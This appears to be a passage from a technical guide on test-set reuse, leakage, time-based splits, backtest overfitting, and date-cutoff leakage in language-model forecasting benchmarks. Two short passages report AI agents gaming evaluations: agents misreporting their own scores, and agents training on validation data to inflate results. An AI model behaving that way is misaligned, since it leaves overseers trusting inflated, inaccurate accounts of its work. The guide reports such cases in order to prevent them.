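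It is still reasonable to try 100 versions. If some really are better, the top scorer will probably be one of them. But the team should not report the score that made it the winner. They should choose the winner on the validation set, then run it and the old version once on the holdout, where luck is equally likely to help either one.

### Which mistakes matter: 2,047 datasets

Roth measured how much this and other mistakes add to AUC in practice, using 2,047 tabular datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct procedure and one with a single deliberate mistake on the same splits, then compared their AUCs. Both used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

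| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test rows included | 0.021 |
| Selecting inputs before the split, with many inputs per row of data | 0.018 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Selecting inputs before the split, with few inputs per row | 0.001 |
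| Fitting a scaler on all the data | 0.000 |

A scaler uses the average and spread of each input to put all inputs on a common scale. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly count fitting it on training and test rows together as leakage. But including the test rows barely changes the averages unless the dataset is tiny, and it reveals nothing about the labels. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for steps that use the labels and for choices based on test scores.

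Part of the 0.040 is luck, and part is the ordinary benefit of choosing a better configuration, since the correct procedure picked one of the 19 at random. To separate the two, Roth used the results for seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices, and assumed that seeds differ only in luck. By this estimate, luck accounted for about 90% of the effect for datasets of around 2,000 rows and 10% for 10,000 rows.

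The 90% figure is uncertain. In another of Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds raised AUC by only 0.016 for random forests and not at all for logistic regression, which would put the share due to luck nearer 40%. The effect of seeds also fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, much faster than the square-root rule predicts, though the two figures come from different groups of datasets.

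Roth also measured how much random testing can overstate performance by comparing it with testing in date order on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. Both methods used training sets of the same size. Random testing gave an AUC that was 0.023 higher on average, but it was higher on only 57% of the datasets. The largest difference was 0.12, on a 20,000-row sample of credit card fraud data, but it was only 0.013 on the full data. On 92 currency datasets, used as a control because past prices are of little use in predicting future ones, the difference was −0.006.

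Most of the datasets are clean academic benchmarks, and Roth warns that they don't represent medical records, financial series or logs from working systems. The main experiments used six common types of model and no neural networks. Roth introduced the mistakes deliberately, and naturally occurring ones may be larger or smaller. Roth used only one dataset to test the effect of keeping whole groups together. The 0.023 figure is not an upper limit, because badly built inputs can leak far more information about the future. Roth also develops a software package designed to prevent these mistakes, though the experiments didn't use it.

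### The reusable holdout

The best-of-N calculation assumes that all the versions exist before anyone sees a score. In practice, developers use each score to design the next version, which can weaken the test far more. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 rows with 10,000 random inputs each and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half the rows for training and half as the holdout.

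A simulated analyst kept the inputs whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout halves, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted each label by a vote among them. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. The standard error is half a point, so even the best of a billion fixed classifiers would gain only about three points by luck. The analyst gained 13 points by checking thousands of inputs against the holdout and combining many small chance correlations.

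Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developers and the holdout. Developers can use the training set as they like. When they submit a version for checking, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the version's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus some random noise), it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores are close.
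3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, deducts one from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Adding noise is a method from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single test row, so developers can't gradually fit a model to those rows. The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted versions it catches grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the inputs carried a weak real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

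The formal guarantee is too conservative to use for planning. With the constants in the proof, it would take about 55 million holdout rows to answer 100 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they added less noise in their experiment.

Models that memorise their training data also cause a practical problem, because one that scores 100% on that data and 80% on new data will exceed the threshold every time and soon use up the budget. But the method works with any other estimate in place of the training score, so the ticket company could use the score on its validation set.

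### Why reuse has often done little harm

Studies of heavily used test sets have found much less damage than the theory allows, even without such protection. In the best-known case, a rebuilt ImageNet test, every score fell, but later models kept their lead over earlier ones. The model with the best score on the original test came third on the new one, though it and the winner both scored 72.2%.

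Recht and colleagues also showed that the choice of images can easily cause such a drop. They asked crowd workers which photos showed a given object, and used their answers to build three new test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test in the set whose photos workers had picked about as often as the old ones. It was 3.2 points lower in a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher in the set of photos that workers picked most often. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had matched the first set to the old test. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

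Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores, but Recht and colleagues concluded the opposite. They did leave open the possibility that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, in which case the gains between models would still be sound.

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison, because its public and private test items usually come from the same random draw. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Using a strict statistical test, they also found more large gaps between the two scores than chance would produce, especially among the top tenth of entries, but the effects were typically smaller than one point of accuracy.

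Part of the explanation is that many of these tests are large. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most entries had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public test items. By the best-of-N formula, luck could add less than half a point there. But size can't explain everything. A speech recognition contest had 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public items. By the same formula, luck could add up to four points there, but the leading entries did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

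Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, which is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. If a model depends on the validation set only through a message chosen from a fixed list of K possible messages, then with 95% confidence its validation score is within

√(ln(40K)/(2n))

of its true score. This is close to the best-of-N calculation, with the number of possible messages in place of the number of versions. A developer may look at thousands of scores, but if the final recipe is short, few different recipes could have come out of the process.

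They tested this with AI agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. One agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only its validation scores. A second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a third had to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data alone. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new best score. In a separate experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, and it did as well on all eight tasks as agents that saw full scores.

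For the 32-token summaries, the formula allows an error of about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The yes-or-no feedback gives a much tighter limit of 4.7 points on 5,000 items, with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. A refined calculation lowered the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the tasks where it applied. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were only 0.0 to 1.9 points.

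### When the reassurance stops

The Kaggle results are not reassuring when the test is small. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had large average gaps between public and private scores. One had not split its items at random, and three had a public or private test of 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but say that a reliable recommendation needs more research. Many tests of AI agents have at most a few hundred tasks.

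As the brain recordings suggest, a dataset can have many rows but few independent cases. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for a way to choose 32 of 107 computer-use tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models, and it tested each method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting that model's score. Over 34 methods, the prediction error on the left-out models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00, so the search had fitted the six models almost perfectly without improving predictions for a new one. Trading strategies carry a similar risk, since a developer can try thousands of rules on a single price history.

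Agents that build machine learning models also lose performance when they choose their own final entry. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions for agents, in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to the use of one validation set for both guiding the search and making the final choice. The figure probably overstates the harm, because an entry chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on that test. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the entries, not with the number of entries. If so, validating every entry on a single fixed split would narrow the gap.

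The risk is greatest with direct access to the validation data. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, to reward memorising. In 38 of 102 checks, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

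When a fresh agent tried to rebuild the models from 128-token summaries, it fell short in all 38 overfitted cases and in only 6 of the other 64. A team that suspects a gain is overfitted could run the same check before using its holdout, by describing the change in a few lines, having someone who has never seen the validation data rebuild it, and seeing whether the gain comes back.

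## Splitting by time

The ticket company needs a time-based split to find out whether a gain will still be there next month. Sorting the tickets by date and dividing the list in two is easy. Most of the work is keeping information from after the cutoff date out of the earlier data.

### Building a time-based test

The company first chooses one cut date for all 12 customers, such as the end of month 10. All training and tuning data must come from before that date. The test period should last about as long as a version normally stays in use, and long enough to cover regular cycles in the work, such as weekends and month-end billing. Because the test keeps the most recent data out of training, the company should retrain the winning version on all 12 months before releasing it.

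People can also carry information across the cut date. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, point out that experienced researchers know how markets behaved in the test period and may unintentionally build that knowledge into a trading strategy. A language model can also introduce information from the test period if its training data extends past the cut date.

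The company then has to rebuild every input as it stood when the ticket arrived. The "resolved by" field must be empty, and the subscription plan must be the one the customer had then. A team's average answer time may count only tickets already closed by then. Even the list of words a model recognises can leak later information, because a product name that first appeared in month 11 shouldn't be on it. Liu (2026) built such lists from the training rows only in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, a study of clicks on advertisements. Many databases overwrite old values, so the only complete solution is to start saving dated copies.

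Company accounts pose the same problem in finance, because they come out months after the year they describe. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, wait six months after the end of a company's financial year before using its accounts in a strategy. Without a delay, the strategy would trade on profits the company had not yet announced.

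Labels need a gap before the cut because they arrive later than the inputs. Suppose the company wants to predict whether a customer will write again within 30 days. The label of a ticket from ten days before the cut depends partly on what happens in the test period. If an outage just after the cut makes everybody write again, a model that trains on that ticket has already seen some of the effect. A training row from day t is safe only if

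t + h + d ≤ c

where h is the time the outcome takes to unfold, d is the delay before somebody records it, and c is the cut date. With 30 days for the outcome and five for recording it, the training data must stop 35 days before the cut. The test can still start right after the cut, as real use would. A gap longer than the labels require makes the test harder than real use, because it deprives the model of recent data that it would have had.

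Finally, the company should repeat the test with several cutoff dates, because a single test period might include an unusual month that happens to suit the new version. It could set cutoffs at the end of months 6, 8 and 10 and test on the two months after each, which gives three non-overlapping tests of 2,400 tickets. Training each model on the six months before its cutoff keeps the amount of training data the same, so a difference in data size can't explain a change in the gain. If the team uses the earlier test periods for tuning, it should leave the last one untouched until tuning is finished.

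### TabReD: a smaller lead on later data

Many public datasets can't be split by time. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models on tabular data, and found leaks in 11. Another 53 probably change over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. The researchers therefore assembled eight dated datasets from industry, covering house prices, insurance, loan defaults, shopping offers, restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and weather.

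To measure the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-based splits of each dataset by sliding a window along it, and three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They compared four methods, averaging the results over 15 training runs per split. One of them, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its lead over the neural networks was smaller on the time-based splits than on the random splits in six of the eight datasets. They suggest that tree models may benefit more from time-based leakage in random splits, but they didn't test this.

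XGBoost kept part of its lead under time-based splits. In the full time-based benchmark, it had the best average rank of any single model, and only a combination of several neural networks ranked higher. The order of the other methods also changed. TabR, a neural network that looks up similar rows in the training data, beat a plain neural network on the insurance and cooking-time data under random splits but lost to it on both in the time-based benchmark.

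Scores on later data also varied more between training runs, so a team needs more runs to measure a gain of the same size.

Rubachev and colleagues also checked whether recent improvements on an older benchmark carried over to TabReD. Combining several networks and encoding numerical inputs in a new way helped on both benchmarks. Looking up similar rows and training for longer had helped consistently on the older benchmark but mostly failed on TabReD. The dates may not fully explain this, because a typical TabReD dataset has 261 inputs, compared with 10 to 23 in older collections. Many of the extra inputs are noisy or nearly duplicate each other, which could make it harder to find truly similar rows.

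### Tuning within the past

A time-based test doesn't determine how to divide the data from before the cut into training and validation sets. Rubachev and colleagues used the latest slice for validation to imitate the final test. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same final test but drew the validation set at random from the whole period before the cut. Scores on the final test improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods.

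Cai and Ye give two reasons. The first is what they call training lag. Suppose the ticket company trains on months 1 to 8, validates on months 9 and 10, and tests on months 11 and 12. The model never trains on months 9 and 10, although they are probably the most like the test months. When Cai and Ye moved the training data closer to the test period and kept the validation and test sets fixed, scores rose by 1.62% on average.

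The other reason is validation bias. The validation data, from month 9, comes directly after the training data, while the test data, from month 11, comes two months later. Validation therefore favours versions that do well over a shorter gap than the one in the test. Reducing this mismatch, with the training and test sets fixed, raised scores by 0.59%. Both figures come from three methods.

Random validation makes final scores vary more between runs. Their standard deviation rose by 154% on average, though two tree-based methods account for much of that and the median rise was 75%. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the most recent data and validating on older data. This improved scores by 2.18%, and the standard deviation rose by only 17%. The method assumes that data change about as much going two months backward as going two months forward, which is less likely to hold if the company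 has just launched a new product.

ModernNCA, another method that looks up similar rows, fell behind a neural network called MLP-PLR when the latest slice was the validation set, but had the better average rank on the same final test when the validation set was random. Some of the apparent weakness of such methods on later data in TabReD therefore came from how Rubachev and colleagues tuned them.

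These results don't support a random final test, because Cai and Ye judged the models on data from after the cut in every comparison. A random validation set, like any random split, may favor a version that gains more than the others from having trained on tickets from the same week, and only the final test on later data protects against this. Another way to avoid training lag is to choose the settings on the latest slice and then retrain on everything before the cut, though this is harder for neural networks that use a validation set to decide when to stop training.

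### One start date can mislead

Liu used a log of 40 million advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014, which recorded the ones people clicked. Liu trained three models on data from 21 to 25 October and tested them separately on each of the next four days, then moved the training and test dates one day later and repeated the experiment. For comparison, Liu also trained and tested the same models on random rows from all ten days.

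At the first start date, AUC on the random test was about 0.014 higher than on the nearest later day for all three models. At the second start date, the difference was between −0.0009 and 0.0008. A team that tested only one start date would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether random splits overstate performance, depending on which date it chose.

Three things weaken this contrast. Extra data may explain part of the 0.014 difference, because the random test's models had 20% more training rows than those at the first start date but only 1% more than those at the second. The near-zero difference applies only to the nearest day, and on the last two test days from the second start date, the random test was ahead by 0.009 to 0.019. The two start dates also share four of their five training days, so they are far from independent.

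In Liu's results, the neural network DeepFM beat logistic regression by 0.0115 on the random test. The table gives its lead on later days.

| Test day | Lead after training to 25 October | Lead after training to 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 26 October | 0.0111 | |
| Monday 27 October | 0.0137 | 0.0105 |
| Tuesday 28 October | 0.0072 | 0.0061 |
| Wednesday 29 October | 0.0066 | 0.0075 |
| Thursday 30 October | | 0.0104 |

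The surviving share ranges from 0.5 to 1.2 and averages about 0.8. The lead was small on the Tuesday and Wednesday for both start dates and larger again on the Thursday, so the particular day seems to matter more than its distance from the training data. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Rules that Liu derived from one start date also did badly at the next. One of these rules concerned recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match recent data, in this case the clicks of the previous six hours. Recalibration made the probabilities less accurate in 16 of 48 cases. At the first start date, the simple rule that recalibration reduces accuracy only on the fourth test day predicted most of the failures. The rule was right in 92% of cases there but 58% at the second start date, where assuming that recalibration never reduces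 accuracy would have been right in 67%.

### What 888 trading strategies did next

Trading is a good field for checking time-based tests because new prices keep arriving after a strategy is finished, so anyone can see how it would have done. Traders judge a strategy by a backtest, which runs it on past prices and lets it use only what was known at each moment. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns.

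Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online backtesting platform. Each strategy had at least six months of price data from after the backtest period. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

Overfitting can't fully explain that, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. A formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a standard error of about 1.4 for an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even those true ratios would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results.

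Still, 2.5% is far below a third, and there is more direct evidence of overfitting. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtests. Later performance was partly predictable, though. A machine learning model using many features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest loss from a peak, explained 17% of the variation on strategies it hadn't seen.

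The winner of Quantopian's first contest described an extreme case in a reply to the paper's announcement. The winner had chosen stocks by searching the web for lists of those that had done well during the backtest period. No trader could have had such a list at the time, so the backtest broke the rule about rebuilding inputs. The strategy did very well in the contest's one month of new data but failed afterwards, so a month was too short to expose even a flaw this serious.

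In the same discussion, Wiecki advised users to hold back the latest six months, run the strategy on them once at the end, and drop it if it does badly. This would protect them from many false gains but also reject some good strategies. By the same formula, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would do worse than a risk-free investment in about a quarter of six-month periods.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

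Bailey and colleagues argue that a single holdout is unsuitable for judging an investment strategy, partly because the result doesn't account for how many versions the researcher tried. That seems too strong if the researcher runs only the chosen version on the holdout, and only once. But investors can rarely check this, and results from a short holdout are noisy anyway. Bailey and colleagues instead propose testing the process of choosing a version, using all the data.

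The ticket company could apply it to its 30 prompts as follows:

1. Make a table with one column for each prompt and one row for each month, and fill in the accuracies. The table must include every prompt that the team seriously tried.
2. Divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks in date order. Here each of the 12 months is a block.
3. Pick half of the blocks for choosing a prompt and keep the other half for testing it. Do this in every possible way. There are 924 ways to pick six months from 12, and 12,870 ways to pick eight blocks from 16.
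4. Each time, find the prompt with the best score on the first half. Then find its rank r among all N prompts on the other half, where the worst prompt has rank 1 and the best has rank N. Calculate ω = r/(N + 1).
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which ω is below one half, meaning that the winner did worse than the median prompt on the other months.

A result near 50% means the team's choice of prompt was no better than a random pick. Bailey and colleagues say a customary standard would be to reject anything above 5%.

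They illustrate the method with a strategy that buys or sells on a certain day of each month, tested with 8,800 possible settings on about four years of artificial prices. On random prices, the best settings reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the probability of overfitting fell to 13%, but the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, so the two cases would have been hard to distinguish from the backtest scores alone.

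More data considerably reduces the probability of overfitting. In another simulation, one of 100 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the rest had a ratio of zero. The probability of overfitting was between 10% and 20% with 1,000 days of returns, and between 0 and 4% with 2,000 days. When the good strategy's ratio was only 1, the probability was 70% to 80% with 1,000 days and 40% to 50% with 2,000. Values that far above 50% occur partly because the simulation fixed each strategy's ratio over the whole period, so a strategy with a lucky first half had to have an unlucky second half.

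The method often chooses a version on later months and tests it on earlier ones, so it measures luck in the choice, not whether a gain will fade. If the backtest uses wrong trading costs or information from the future, the error affects every block and the method can't detect it. Leaving failed versions out of the table makes the result look better than it is. A high figure doesn't always mean that the versions are bad, because 30 equally good prompts will also change rank from month to month. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using this figure to choose a strategy, since that would overfit the figure. If the company applies the method to trained models instead of prompts, each month's accuracy has to come from a model that didn't train on that month.

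### Published predictors: luck, trading and other countries

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, divided the decline of 97 published stock predictors between luck and investors who traded on them. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bets against the fifth with the worst. The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the period the original study used, 0.40% between then and publication, and 0.26% after publication. A regression that compares each predictor with itself gives falls of 26% before publication and 58% after it.

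The division relies on knowing when each predictor's original data ended and when the predictor was published. If researchers found a pattern by luck, the luck ends with their data, so its whole effect should be visible before publication. That makes 26% an upper limit for luck. The true figure may be lower because an average of 56 months passed between the end of the data and publication, and some investors will have read early drafts and traded on them in that time. For the same reason, McLean and Pontiff call the other 32 points a lower bound on the effect of publication.

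Trading became cheaper over the decades, which could have eroded all such patterns whether or not anybody published them. To test this, McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with each other within the same month, and returns still fell by 53% after publication. Two other results also suggest that trading on the published patterns contributed to the fall. After publication, people traded more in the stocks concerned, and returns fell less where those stocks were expensive or risky to trade. The evidence for luck is weaker than the 26% suggests. In the first year after the original data ended, returns hardly fell, whereas a purely lucky pattern would have vanished at once. That estimate is imprecise, though, because it covers only 12 months per predictor.

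Chen and colleagues generated 29,000 ratios from company accounts without any theory, and kept those that had predicted returns well (a t-statistic above 2) in the same periods as 200 published predictors. The published predictors later earned 53% of their original returns, and the mined ratios earned 51% of theirs. This similar decline makes it harder to say that publishing a particular paper caused its predictor to weaken. But the search mostly rediscovered the themes of the published papers, such as investment and share issues, so investors who traded on the papers would have reduced the mined ratios' returns too.

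The strongest patterns that such a search would have found in 1980 kept their full returns on average from 1981 to 2004. After 2004, they earned only about 40% as much as in the original period. They would rightly have passed a time-based test in the 1990s, but that test couldn't have shown how long they would last.

Most of the original studies used American data, so foreign stocks provide a further check. Predictors that were flukes of American price history should fail abroad, but they have generally held up. Across 39 stock markets, the United States is the only one where the predictors' returns reliably fell after publication. This can't rule out luck, since stock markets move together and a fluke in one may show up in others in the same years. But luck would not explain why returns persisted abroad after publication while American returns fell. More likely, the patterns were real everywhere,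 and obstacles to trading kept investors from exploiting them as fully outside the United States. If so, the later American data made the predictors look less real than they were because investors were already acting on them, much as Kearnes warned that using a model changes the data that will later test it.

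## Dated tests for language models

A time-based split works because the team controls what its model trains on, but a team that builds on a commercial language model lacks that control. Suppose the ticket company replaces its own model with a commercial one and tests it on tickets from months 11 and 12. If the model's developer kept collecting web text after month 12, the training data may include public bug reports and outage notices about the same faults, so the company's cut date does little to keep information about those faults out of training. The relevant date is the model's training cutoff, which is the developer's approximate date for the end of its training data. A model that can search the web may also find text published after its cutoff.

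Much of the research on this problem comes from forecasting. To find out quickly whether a language model predicts events well, researchers run a backtest, in which they ask the model to predict, as if from a past date, events whose outcomes they already know. A high score may come from good forecasting or from news of the outcomes in the model's training data.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users where answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the main training run, and data from later stages, such as users' ratings of answers, can add newer information. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model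 reported no meeting. When told beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers can't confirm that this was a leak, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge cutoffs more systematically. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public that month, such as an interest rate decision. A model's accuracy is typically high for the early months, then declines and levels off. They took the first month at the low level as the model's cutoff.

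| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The boundary for Sol is four months after the stated date, though it moved between March and June when Li and colleagues resampled the questions. The boundary for Haiku 4.5 matches its stated month, but Anthropic gives a second date, July 2025, for the end of all the model's training data. A tester needs the later of the two dates. Accuracy also declines gradually around a cutoff. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level, probably because people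 keep writing about an event for months after it happens.

A stated cutoff can also be later than the end of a model's reliable knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that reliable knowledge in gpt-oss-120b ended in September 2023, though its stated cutoff was July 2024. Prompting the model for its cutoff produced September 2021, so asking a model does not replace measuring.

Having later facts in memory doesn't always improve a model's forecasts. Li and colleagues asked Sol to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share. It came close in 87% of cases for results published before its knowledge boundary, the point where its knowledge begins to thin out, and in 31% for results published after. But when it forecast earnings from documents available at the time, its error didn't rise significantly more after the boundary than an older model's did on the same questions. When ranking US shares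 and funds by their next month's return, four models did worse relative to the older model after their boundaries, but the later period was only three to six months long, and the same comparison on Chinese assets showed no significant change.

The safest date to use is the model's release date, since its training data can't be newer. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough in practice, but cutoffs are now so close to releases that the two rules give nearly the same date. Even the release date fails if the developer later adds news to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Telling the model to act as if its cutoff were earlier is a poor alternative. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an experiment that tried this on models that don't reason step by step. They left out information about the causes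 or effects of a later event only about 19% of the time.

### Questions that give away their answers

Some backtests leak answers even to a model with no later knowledge, because of how the researchers chose the questions. In 2021 somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a test compiled in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known, the answer has to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another by Tao and colleagues were trivial for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test.

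Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a different bias, because news reports cover what happened and rarely mention the dull things that didn't. On yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from news, even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy. Many of the questions were also far too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is like this, though they call the judgement subjective. A later cut date wouldn't expose a gain that depends on these cues, since the questions before and after it were written in the same way.

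A forecasting test can also contain far fewer independent cases than questions, because many answers can depend on the same event. For example, a forecaster in 2023 might have to answer hundreds of questions about American politics in 2025 while thinking that either party is equally likely to win the presidential election. The careful approach is to give probabilities that account for both outcomes. A forecaster who instead assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly has about a 50% chance of an excellent score, and may well rank first.

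### Search tools that return later text

Most forecasting systems search the web, and most backtests rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the filter to the day each question opened and fetched around 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day. At least one page contained a major leak for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

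Some pages had changed since they were first published. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages held old articles but had a sidebar linking to current news, or displayed the wrong date. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which was enough to answer whether there would be one by 2024. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cut date was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

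El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks improved forecasts. They used the squared error of a probability forecast, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, a model without search had an error of 0.244. Its error was 0.242 with only the clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked strongly. A team that added search to its forecaster and tested it on those questions would see a large gain, almost all of it from leaked answers. These were the worst cases, though, and the same language model both graded the pages and made the forecasts.

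On a wider set of questions, part of the gain from search was real. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, broke models' explanations into single claims, dated each one and estimated how much it influenced the prediction. On 827 questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs, later facts made up under 1% of the influential reasoning without search and 17% to 19% with date-filtered search. They then built a system that checks every claim's date and discards the late ones. On an older set of questions, search improved Qwen3.5's score by 4.9 points, of which 3.4 remained with the checking system. Search improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by only 0.3 points, none of which remained.

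Search rankings can reveal later events even if a filter blocks every page published after the cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, a page about the mechanics of the Electoral College ranked highly because the search engine had picked up the connection from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Storing a copy of the web at the time keeps the pages unchanged, but the ranking can still reveal later events if a present-day search engine chooses among them. The other option is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. *OracleProto* (2026) lists ForecastBench and FutureX among the projects that do so.

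### Why scores before and after the cutoff prove little

The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treats worse later scores as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran this check on questions whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. They used ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and compared its squared error with the human crowd's. Relative to the crowd, four of five leading models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, so the check wrongly indicated leakage.

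This relies on the stated cutoffs being accurate, and 30 days wouldn't cover an error as large as the one for Sol. Zhang and Stadie therefore also scored all five models over one common period. The gaps collapsed together even though the models have different cutoffs. That would be surprising if each model had memorised outcomes up to its own hidden date.

The likelier reason for the failures is that recent information improves forecasts even without leakage. A model whose training data end in January has information about a bill's committee stage and can forecast a March vote well. By September the bill has new amendments and there may be a new minister, so the model's information is out of date. Its forecasts get worse further from the cutoff even if its training data contain none of the outcomes being forecast. Leakage produces the same pattern, because the training data include outcomes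 from before the cutoff but not later ones.

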